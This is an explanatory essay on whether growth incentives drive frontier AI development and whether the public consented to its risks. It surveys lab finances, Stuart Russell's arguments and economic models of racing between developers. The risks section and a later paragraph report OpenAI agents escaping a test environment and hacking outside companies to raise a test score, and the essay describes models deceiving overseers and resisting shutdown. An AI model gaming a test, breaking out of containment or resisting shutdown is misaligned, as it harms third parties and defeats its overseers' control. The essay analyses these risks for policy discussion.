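# Growth incentives in frontier AI development and public consent to its risks

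## The two charges against frontier AI developers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train these models, and several leaders of these companies have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Critics bring two charges against the companies. The first is that competition for growth in revenue, computing power and capability sets the pace of development. The second is that the people who would suffer in a catastrophe, potentially everyone alive, never agreed to the risk.

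The best-known frontier developers are American. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes Gemini. Meta and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, also train large models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind, and they let anyone download many of their models. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle build and rent out much of the computing capacity the industry uses.

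### What the risks are

Misuse is the easiest risk to picture. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the main fears are that AI could make it much easier for people to design biological weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or cripple critical infrastructure.

Loss of control differs in that the danger comes from the AI system itself. A sufficiently autonomous model might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. A small version of this has already happened. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. They did it to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

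Economic upheaval is another risk, and it requires neither a criminal nor a rogue system. In February 2026, shares in Indian outsourcing firms plunged on fears that AI assistants would replace customer service and technical support workers, Courthouse News reported in *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

Some of the starkest estimates come from inside the companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The two figures measure different things, though people often quote them together. Hubinger's is for extinction within a decade, while Amodei's covers a wider range of bad outcomes with no deadline. Both are personal judgments, since there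 is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Some readers took Hubinger's statement for fear marketing because it came weeks before Anthropic's share sale. But Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, and others had given similar numbers for years, which makes the marketing theory less likely but doesn't show that the numbers are right.

Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that is already happening. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points to data centers, military AI, and the fortunes executives make in the meantime. Even if Lennard is right about priorities, the two charges still stand, because people can ask who agreed to a data center or a weapon as well as who agreed to a chance of extinction.

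### How growth incentives arise

A growth incentive is a financial or competitive reason for a firm to expand faster than it otherwise would. In frontier AI, it comes from how companies pay for their models.

Training a model and running it for customers take enormous computing power. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, linked that power to the company's revenue in a January 2026 essay, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. CalcSnippets' *OpenAI's Business Flywheel Data Might Be the Most Brutal Argument Yet* reproduces the figures. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Its annualized revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion in the same years. Three years of figures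 cannot show which drives the other. Probably each feeds the other, since more capacity allows better products and more customers, and more sales help pay for capacity.

OpenAI's sales do not cover its costs, so it needs outside capital. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 the quarter before. The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which is why some reports give the loss as $13.5 billion. An operating loss is also different from a net outflow of cash.

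Investors in a company with losses of that size are paying for what it may earn later, so they watch its growth closely. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, no higher than two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The same article describes hesitant investors and a $20 billion funding round that OpenAI was struggling to close, even after lowering its target.

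Growth, in turn, depends on having a model that customers prefer to competitors' models. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits the jump partly to demand for OpenAI's newer models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, links the stall that followed to a model that disappointed customers. These two episodes make the link between models and growth look stronger than it is, because OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively over the summer and pushed harder to sell AI agents, as Dina reports. Still, OpenAI's own *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes a cycle in which more capable models do more valuable work, more people adopt them, revenue grows, and that revenue helps pay for the next round of computing power.

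Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, compiled the plans of five companies that together expect to spend up to $828 billion on data centers, chips and other infrastructure in 2026. Four of the five had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more on such investments than their operations brought in.

| Company | Expected capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
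|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Negative |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Negative |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Up to $88 billion | Negative |

Commitments for later years are even larger. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of it and Meta for more than $800 billion. The total needs some care because it mixes short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years, the companies report their figures differently, and some of the money is unrelated to data centers. But a company that has signed a long lease must pay for the building even if it later wants to slow down, which gives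 it a reason to keep the building in use.

Investors do not always push for speed. They want growth, but they can punish a company for spending too much to get it. On October 30, 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors were alarmed by this spending and partly because the chipmaker Intel issued a poor forecast. The need for outside money also differs from firm to firm. Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November, had an operating loss of only $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, Dina reports, although Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through partners differently. OpenAI is therefore the clearest case of the loop, and the pressure on its rivals is less even.

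### Russell's statement of the charges

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made both charges more bluntly than most. He has studied AI for over 40 years and published one of its standard textbooks in 1995. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell told AFP that the chief executive of each of the main AI companies "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone because investors would fire them. He said some had admitted this publicly and others privately, Courthouse News reported.

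Russell returned to the point in a podcast that Gardels discusses in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. He said that if a chief executive announced that the company would release nothing more until it had solved the problem of controlling such systems, the company would go out of business, the investors would dismiss the executive, and "no good would come of it". Russell calls this a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, yet all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. Economists have built formal models of such races. Russell's version depends on the executives wanting everyone to stop. The evidence offered for this is that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both said they would stop if everyone else did.

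The second charge is that the companies are playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth "without our permission", as quoted in TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*. Speaking to AFP, Russell instead blamed governments, calling it "a total dereliction of duty" to let private companies take such a gamble. *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, a January 2026 interview in the German newspaper Handelsblatt, records the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should come only when there is a way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. Permission might require meeting those conditions, though theories of consent differ on whether broad acceptance would be enough.

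The private conversations behind the first charge are limited evidence, because the public knows of them only through Russell and executives have an obvious interest in blaming investors, which makes the decision look like someone else's. Employees' testimony supports the charge. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which acknowledges that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one laboratory from slowing by itself, according to Axios. However, OpenAI paused its own training after the July break-in, and nobody fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for it, so investors evidently tolerate some delay. Russell doubts they would tolerate a long pause with no end date while rivals kept working.

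The two charges are also in tension. The more investors constrain the executives, the less those executives are to blame for the gamble, and the more responsible is whoever could change the rules for all of them. That may be why Russell criticized governments most sharply.

### Other explanations of the pace

Companies might move just as fast for reasons that have little to do with growth, such as rivalry between states. Axios notes that American laboratories and policymakers fear the United States would hand the lead to China if it slowed alone. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, compares the contest to the Cold War, when great powers stockpiled weapons for fear that a rival would overtake them.

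Belief in AI's benefits is another motive. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will count each year of delay in lives lost. In a talk that Goldman Sachs summarized in *OpenAI's Sarah Friar on the investment needed to advance AI*, Friar said that an AI might find a cure for cancer and discussed how much investment the United States needs to keep an edge in the AI race. The last motive is scientific ambition. Building a machine that thinks is one of the oldest goals of computer science, and many researchers would pursue it even without shareholders.

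Public statements reveal little about which of these motives drives a company, because companies profess several at once. OpenAI, for example, describes abundant intelligence as part of both its mission to benefit humanity and the "economic engine" of its business. Companies' behavior is more informative, especially when the motives favor different actions.

One test of why American companies are racing would be how they respond to a common rule, meaning a limit on speed or risk that binds every developer. If they race mainly against each other for customers and capital, a rule covering all of them should remove most of the pressure, and they should accept it. If fear of China drives them, they should resist a purely American rule but accept one that China also observed. The employees' petition asks for an international framework, which fits either explanation.

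By contrast, a company motivated by belief in the benefits should favor medicine over more profitable uses when computing power is short, and it should not much mind if a competitor finds the cure first. According to Landymore, OpenAI responded to the reports of flat revenue by pointing to its advertising business and to opportunities in cybersecurity. We would expect that response from a company driven by growth, although a company that believes in the benefits also needs revenue. Scientific ambition is a reason to build a model quickly, but it gives little reason to rush the model to market. It is also hard to reconcile with a petition for slower progress that some of the scientists signed.

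Strong evidence would come from events that change one motive and leave the others alone, such as a funding shortage. If a laboratory short of investors brings its releases forward, that suggests growth is the motive. If it reacts only to new Chinese models, that suggests rivalry between states. Internal records of why a launch date moved would be stronger evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. The motives also reinforce each other, since investors fund the scientists' ambitions partly because they believe in the benefits. The first charge is therefore more useful as a question of how much slower development would be without the growth incentive if everything else stayed the same.

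### Three separate questions

Critics and defenders of the companies often conflate three questions: whether competition causes the speed of AI development, whether that speed raises the risk, and whether the companies impose the risk without consent. Answering yes to one does not settle the other two.

Even without competition, a government project with no shareholders could move recklessly fast, and so could a monopoly whose founder was in a hurry. Evidence about investors can only establish what is pushing today's companies.

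Russell's argument that speed creates risk, as Gardels sets it out, compares how long it will take AI systems to become capable enough to escape human control with how long it will take researchers to learn how to control them. Danger begins when the first period becomes shorter than the second, which may happen well before anyone notices a problem. Most of the people Russell talks to think this point has already passed. He argues that competition worsens both sides of the comparison, because it brings more capable systems sooner and keeps staff working on the next version instead of on control.

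Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Axios reports that Altman has argued for it, saying society needs time to "harden" against new capabilities. Slowing down helps only if people use the time, so a delay would achieve little if safety research slowed just as much. A delay that bound only careful developers might let careless ones take the lead. Delay would also postpone the medical benefits, if they are real. And for some harms speed may hardly matter, since a model that helps a criminal build a weapon is dangerous whether it took one year or five to develop.

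Consent is a separate matter. Risk imposition means raising the chance that someone else is harmed, whether or not the harm ever occurs, and even a slow, careful, non-commercial laboratory could do it. If its work carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, people could still object that nobody had asked them. Conversely, a legislature might knowingly approve a fast and dangerous program, and its citizens would then have agreed, in at least one sense. Axios likens the insiders' estimates to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The analogy understates the problem in one respect, because those passengers can get off the plane, while even someone who has never used a chatbot has no way to escape an AI catastrophe.

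## Economic models of the race between developers

Russell's prisoner's dilemma assumes that each company does better by carrying on, whatever its rivals do. Whether this is true depends on how much a head start is worth, how much danger speed adds, and whether rivals would notice if a firm slowed down or cheated. Economists study such questions with game theory, working out what each firm would do if it chose its best response to the others. They call an outcome an equilibrium when no firm could gain by changing only its own choice.

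"Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presented an early model of an AI race. As Polborn (2025) summarizes it in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, several teams compete to build advanced AI, and each decides how much caution to give up for speed. Only one team succeeds, and its caution alone determines whether a catastrophe follows. The article mainly examines how the race changes when teams know more about their own strength and their position. The teams choose once and cannot react to each other. In 2026 economists returned to the problem with models that vary the number of firms, let firms respond to each other over time, and quantify the forces involved.

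### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach AGI, meaning systems that match or exceed humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, but the firm then takes longer to reach it. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda teach, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for everyone.

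If the same total resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. A monopolist that spends more on safety only delays winning the prize, but a firm with five rivals may lose it altogether, and that firm's caution does little good if a less careful rival builds AGI first.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that firms still race when there are so many of them that reaching AGI has negative expected value even for the winner. A firm expects to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level.

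Some invented payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose winning safely is worth 100 to a firm, losing safely is worth nothing, and a catastrophe costs every firm 300. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, winning has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60. As more firms enter and cut back on safety, that chance rises. At 25% the expected value of winning is zero, and at 40% it is −60. Every firm would then prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while others continue still faces the 40% chance of catastrophe, with no chance of the prize, and expects −120, so it stays in. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

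This would explain why an executive might ask for regulation and spend billions on the race in the same week. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, says such calls need not come from public spirit, since a common rule spares each firm the pressure to sacrifice safety. An executive's sincere wish for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the executive would hold back without one.

The model complicates the first charge against the developers, that growth in computing power is a source of danger. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the chance of catastrophe only when the number of firms is above the critical number, and lower it when the number is below. With few firms, extra resources can allow more safety work as well as more speed, so a limit on computing power could backfire.

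Polborn's 2025 model, published a year earlier, casts doubt on the result about the number of firms. In it, two rivals are more dangerous than one developer, but a third and fourth can make the race safer. Each firm chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, rather than how to divide a budget. Looser restrictions make a stronger product, and the loosest choice by any firm sets the risk for all. With N equal rivals, the increase in a firm's chance of winning from a little more recklessness is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two firms, about 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. The increase shrinks because one firm's extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals. Whether breaking up the industry would increase the danger therefore depends on what a firm gives up by being careful, and on whose carelessness causes the catastrophe.

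### Racing against a safety threshold

Firms can also watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant rate slower than full speed.

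There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate that either stays constant or rises as the firm moves further past the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks, more weakly, with its rival's. If both firms start at the threshold, they are pacing when both advance exactly as fast as safety does and racing when both go at full speed.

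The outcome depends on the effective hazard. Because the danger may rise over time under racing, Fudenberg and Koh define this hazard as the constant disaster rate that would make endless racing worth the same to a firm. They compare it with two cutoffs. Here *a* is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, *b* is how strongly its rival's capability lowers it, and *g* is the speed of safety. The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), is the extra profit growth two firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*a*, is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. In one of their examples, *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

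| Effective hazard in the example | Which behavior can last | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | Joint racing pays both firms more than joint pacing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of its rival |
| Above 1 | Only pacing | Even against a rival that always races, a leader gains by slowing for a while |

When the hazard is low, no private arrangement to pace can hold. Either firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing, and that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing. When the hazard is high, a leader at the threshold gains more from a period without risk than it loses by letting its rival narrow the gap, so it will not race forever.

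Faster safety progress and greater danger both favor pacing. Patience also favors it if the danger grows as the race goes on, because the worst hazards come late and an impatient firm gives them little weight. Investors who demand quick returns would therefore push firms toward racing, even without urging them to beat competitors.

Even in the "only pacing" region, whether firms pace depends on where they start. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up sacrifices too much growth and leaves the firms exposed to danger throughout the wait. Both then keep racing, even under the strategy that would have them pace from a safer position. Most of Russell's contacts believe that AI capability has already outrun the means to control it. If they are right, firms could be in a region where pacing was once possible and still have no private reason to begin.

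### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Game theorists distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt, in which a firm does best to hold back if its rival does the same, and to race only if its rival races. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Firms in a stag hunt need assurance that their rivals will hold back, while firms in a prisoner's dilemma need a change in their payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

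Below the lower cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh's race is a third kind of game, which game theorists call a deadlock. Each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, so neither would gain from an agreement to pace. Racing may still harm the public, but the firms' payoffs do not include that harm. If an executive here said they wanted to stop, that wish would not reflect the firm's financial interest.

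Between the cutoffs, the answer turns on whether firms can see and respond to each other. Take the example above, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capability exceeds safety. Suppose each firm must fix its speed at the start and never change it. Fudenberg and Koh's payoff formula then gives these values for a firm, per unit of its starting profit:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
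|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Firm races | 0.42 | 0.34 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither races (0.40) than if both do (0.34). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a table with the same order of payoffs to present the case for racing between states, which it then rejects.

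If each firm can see what the other is doing and respond at once, a firm that breaks away no longer gets 0.42. Its rival starts racing too, and both end up with 0.34, which is less than the 0.40 they get from pacing. With the same technology and profits, the game is now a stag hunt, in which pacing lasts if both firms expect it to. Above the upper cutoff, even a secret race would not benefit a firm, so pacing can last however slowly the firms learn of each other's actions.

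When firms can hide their capabilities, the middle region moves back toward the prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model inside the company and deploying it, and a rival learns of the model only at deployment. A firm can race unseen for the whole lag and keep its lead after the rival finds out. Pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. In the worked example, the limit is about 0.6 of the economic model's time units, which have no fixed length in months. Outside evaluators who track unreleased models would shorten the time those models stay hidden. A firm might admit them out of self-interest, because a rival that can see its progress may be willing to hold back.

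In the model, a system creates no risk until it is deployed. That assumption is doubtful, because the July break-in by OpenAI's agents started inside a test environment. If internal systems are dangerous too, secrecy about them hides risk as well as progress.

Better monitoring can also discourage firms from stopping first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. When risk is high, each firm would stop if its rival did, but would rather stop second, after confirming that the rival has quit. Faster news makes stopping first more useful because the rival can follow sooner, but it also means that a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, both race until disaster.

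Hassabis and Amodei are willing to stop if everyone else does, but players in both games have that preference, so it does not show which game they are in. It would be more informative to know whether a firm would still hold back if its rivals had stopped and it could continue in secret. Amodei complained at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get, which suggests he is unsure what rivals would do in that position. Russell's description fits best when the danger is moderate and rivals cannot see each other's work.

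### The prize and the hazard externality

Neither model quantifies how much slower the industry would be without competition. Gan (2026) tries to do so in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* by separating two reasons why firms go too fast. One is the contest for a commercial prize. A firm that arrives earlier improves its odds of winning by lowering its rivals' odds, so the industry as a whole gains no extra prize.

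The other is the hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk a developer creates that falls on others. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any firm destroys the value of all of them, so one of three equal developers counts only a third of the loss its speed adds. The model includes losses to rival companies but not to the public, so the real externality is much larger than the one Gan measures.

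The model covers a takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a firm that moves more slowly knows more about how to control its AI when it reaches each dangerous level of capability.

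Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a firm will accept it. If a common rule binds every firm to the same research share, the delay must remove 0.25% of cumulative hazard, which equals the monthly cost of waiting for profits. Cumulative hazard is the danger added up over the whole period and is not quite the same as a probability. The hazard externality raises the requirement to 0.75%, because each of the three firms counts only a third of the benefit. The contest between firms adds another 7.5 percentage points, so a racing firm requires about 8.3%, or 33 times as much as under the common rule.

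| | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing firms | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three firms, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 75% is a scenario input, not an estimate. Gan took it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set up the model to reproduce both. The common-rule results depend on those inputs and the rest of the model being right. Gan's paper also reports a lower figure of 4.1%, but this requires every firm to devote 25% of its computing power to safety as well as obey the common rule. Racing firms that devote the same share to safety face a 53.6% chance of catastrophe.

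Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe when firms race, which the common rule lowers to 3.8%. A racing firm then demands 1.7% for a month of delay, about seven times the figure under the common rule. Racing firms still move too fast from the industry's own point of view, but by far less than before.

The share of the added risk that comes from the contest depends on which force Gan removes first. In the 75% scenario, removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts it to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A firm that counts only a third of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight against it. Averaged over both orders, the contest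 explains 65% of the gap in the 75% scenario and 44% in the 25% scenario. Competition for the prize is therefore the main cause only if the danger is high to begin with.

### Why a small slowdown buys so little time

The length of the takeoff period follows from a formula. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace. Together these assumptions make research capacity double every 12 months when the research share stays the same. If a firm spends *x* percent of its computing power on research, its arrival time *T*, in months, satisfies

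2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At a 50% research share, the square root is 1 and *T* is 18 months, as it should be. Halving the share to 25% makes the square root √2, or about 1.414. Multiplying that by 2^(18/12) − 1, which is about 1.828, gives 2.586, and adding 1 makes the right-hand side 3.586. That is 2 to the power of 1.842, so *T* is 12 × 1.842, or about 22.1 months.

Halving the research effort delays arrival by only about four months, because half the computing power still gives about 70% of the pace and a slower firm does its later research on much larger machines. To stretch 18 months to 69, firms must cut research to 0.06% of their computing power, which nearly halts it. The 5.8% figure therefore doesn't support a modest slowdown. A modest slowdown looks more like the version with at most a year of delay, where the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

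### One firm's restraint and open publication

Gan tests what happens if a firm that believes in pacing slows down first, by holding one of the three firms at the common-rule share of 0.06% and letting the others respond. The others reduce their shares only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds all three firms. The restrained firm eliminates most of its own contribution to the danger, but it would still suffer from a catastrophe that either rival caused.

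Whether rivals slow down at all is uncertain. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors respond to a credible commitment by becoming more cautious. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what a company is worth without it, and by speeding up if the prize is small. The model's baseline is exactly at the threshold between these two responses.

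A pledge by all the firms would be unstable for a different reason. Once everyone has slowed to the common-rule pace, another month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25%, far less than a racing firm would require to accept the delay, so each firm has a reason to break the pledge. Safety requirements without a speed limit also lose part of their effect. When Gan raises every firm's safety spending to 25%, racing firms raise their research share from 50% to 75%, because safer development makes speed less risky for them. Gan therefore predicts that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

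More surprisingly, Gan finds that open publication would slow development. If every firm immediately published all its capability findings, no firm could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each firm's research would also advance every other firm's models, so the firm would take into account all of the danger added across the industry instead of a third. With both reasons for excessive speed gone, the firms would choose the same pace as under the common rule.

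Real publication falls far short of that ideal because firms release findings late and keep some of them private, which restores part of the head start. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the findings too. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, so the model omits the risk that criminals might use published methods to build weapons. The result is more useful for explaining why secrecy makes racing worthwhile than for arguing that firms should publish everything.

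### Testing the assumptions

The models' results depend heavily on how much the winner takes. When Gan makes the contest half as sensitive to a head start, racing firms cut their research share from 50% to 8% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. When the contest is twice as sensitive, they put everything except safety spending into research. Polborn shows that when a small advantage almost guarantees victory, firms become extremely reckless even if they value the prize far less than they fear the catastrophe.

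*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) takes this assumption to its limit. The loser gets almost nothing and suffers any catastrophe the winner causes. Because a catastrophe harms both players equally, the harm cancels out when a player decides whether to deploy first, and even a larger disaster would not deter the race. Tan contrasts this with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. The models differ on whether waiting makes anyone safer. In Tan's race it does not, because an opponent is about to deploy anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader's speed determines how far capability gets ahead of safety, so slowing down gives some protection until the rival catches up.

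We have good reason to doubt that the winner would take everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first state to build AGI could completely dominate the others. The doubt is stronger for companies, because their customers can switch to a better model next month. OpenAI's revenue stalled after one disappointing release, which suggests that a lead is easily lost. This makes reaching any one milestone first less valuable, but it also makes firms afraid to miss the next release. Models with a single prize at the end of the race do not capture that pressure well.

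Another objection to the trade-off between speed and safety is that safety researchers may need powerful models to study, and those models may themselves help with safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as one of the main arguments for racing. If it is correct, slowing capability also slows safety. Fudenberg and Koh rule this out by assuming that safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, and Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at a steady monthly rate when safety spending stays the same. The case for pacing depends heavily on this assumption. When Gan removes safety learning altogether, even the common rule would not slow development, because delay then only adds months of exposure to dangerous systems.

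Spending on safety can also help a firm compete by attracting customers. A bank is unlikely to give a model access to its accounts if the model leaks data or ignores instructions, and a company known for reliable systems may be able to charge more. Safety probably helps sales when buyers can observe it and it protects them, but this is much less clear for the risk of a global catastrophe. A customer who pays extra to reduce that risk gets only a tiny part of the benefit, and a cheaper supplier's customers get the same protection without paying for it. A model can also be dependable in an office and still be dangerous in ways no customer would notice. Customer demand therefore weakens the trade-off more for everyday faults than for the catastrophes in these models.

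Firms also care about more than profit. Their executives and employees would die in an extinction too, and some of them joined the industry because they worried about it. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms take social losses into account. But good intentions at one company may not help much. In Polborn's model, all firms end up with the same level of caution, and the firm most willing to gamble determines whether a safer level can last. A firm that imposed tighter restrictions than its rivals would lower its own chance of winning without making the world safer.

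### What the models can show about real firms

These models prove that, under their assumptions, profit-seeking firms could race toward an outcome they all dislike, and that such firms could also hold back without a government forcing them to. They identify what to measure, such as how long a lead lasts and how quickly rivals learn about unreleased systems. They cannot establish how large the danger is or which region of the models describes the industry. RAND, a research organization, gives a similar caution about its own model of international competition over AGI, which it says leaves out much of the complexity of the present race.

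Gan's comparison of 18 months with 55 should not be read as an estimate of how much the growth incentive speeds up AI development. Gan assumed that racing firms devote half their computing power to research, then worked out how strong the contest had to be to make them do so. Discounting and the hazard externality explain a small part of the speed, and Gan attributes all the rest to the contest. The model leaves out fear of China, scientific ambition and belief in AI's benefits, so if these make firms hurry, their effect is counted as part of the contest's.

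The models also leave out the financing loop on which the first charge largely depends. The firms in Gan's model have no investors to satisfy and need no revenue during the takeoff period. A real company that cut research to almost nothing would have far more computing power for paying customers, which might help its finances for a while. But it might also lose those customers to a better model and be unable to fund its next data center. Evidence from firms that have paused, and from what their rivals did next, would be more useful than another calibration for judging which effect is larger.

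In Gan's version, even the common rule maximizes the developers' combined value and counts a catastrophe only as the loss of that value. A legislature choosing the pace would also have to count everyone else's lives, which is a reason for more delay, and the benefits of AI to people outside the companies, which are a reason for less.

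## OpenAI's change from a capped-profit company to a public benefit corporation

Economic models of the AI race take a firm's profit motive as given, but OpenAI once tried to restrain its own by capping investors' returns and putting a charity in control of the business. It removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

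### How the profit cap worked

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so OpenAI relied on donors. Musk gave $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's *Our structure* says it did this because it needed to scale up research and deployment. Investors could make a profit, but only up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. Any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

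Under the cap, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would have earned $3 billion in an ordinary company, the nonprofit would have received the other $2 billion.

A cap can also change which risks an investor wants a company to take. Suppose a careful plan is certain to return 80 times the investment, while a reckless plan has even odds of returning 300 times or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns 150 times on average, so an investor who cares only about the average prefers it. A cap of 100 times lowers that average to 50, so the investor prefers the careful plan. But the cap makes no difference when every outcome falls below it. The same investor would still give up a certain doubling for an even chance of ten times the money. The cap therefore weakened the attraction of an enormous prize, which drives the race in Gan's model, but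 not the everyday pressure to grow.

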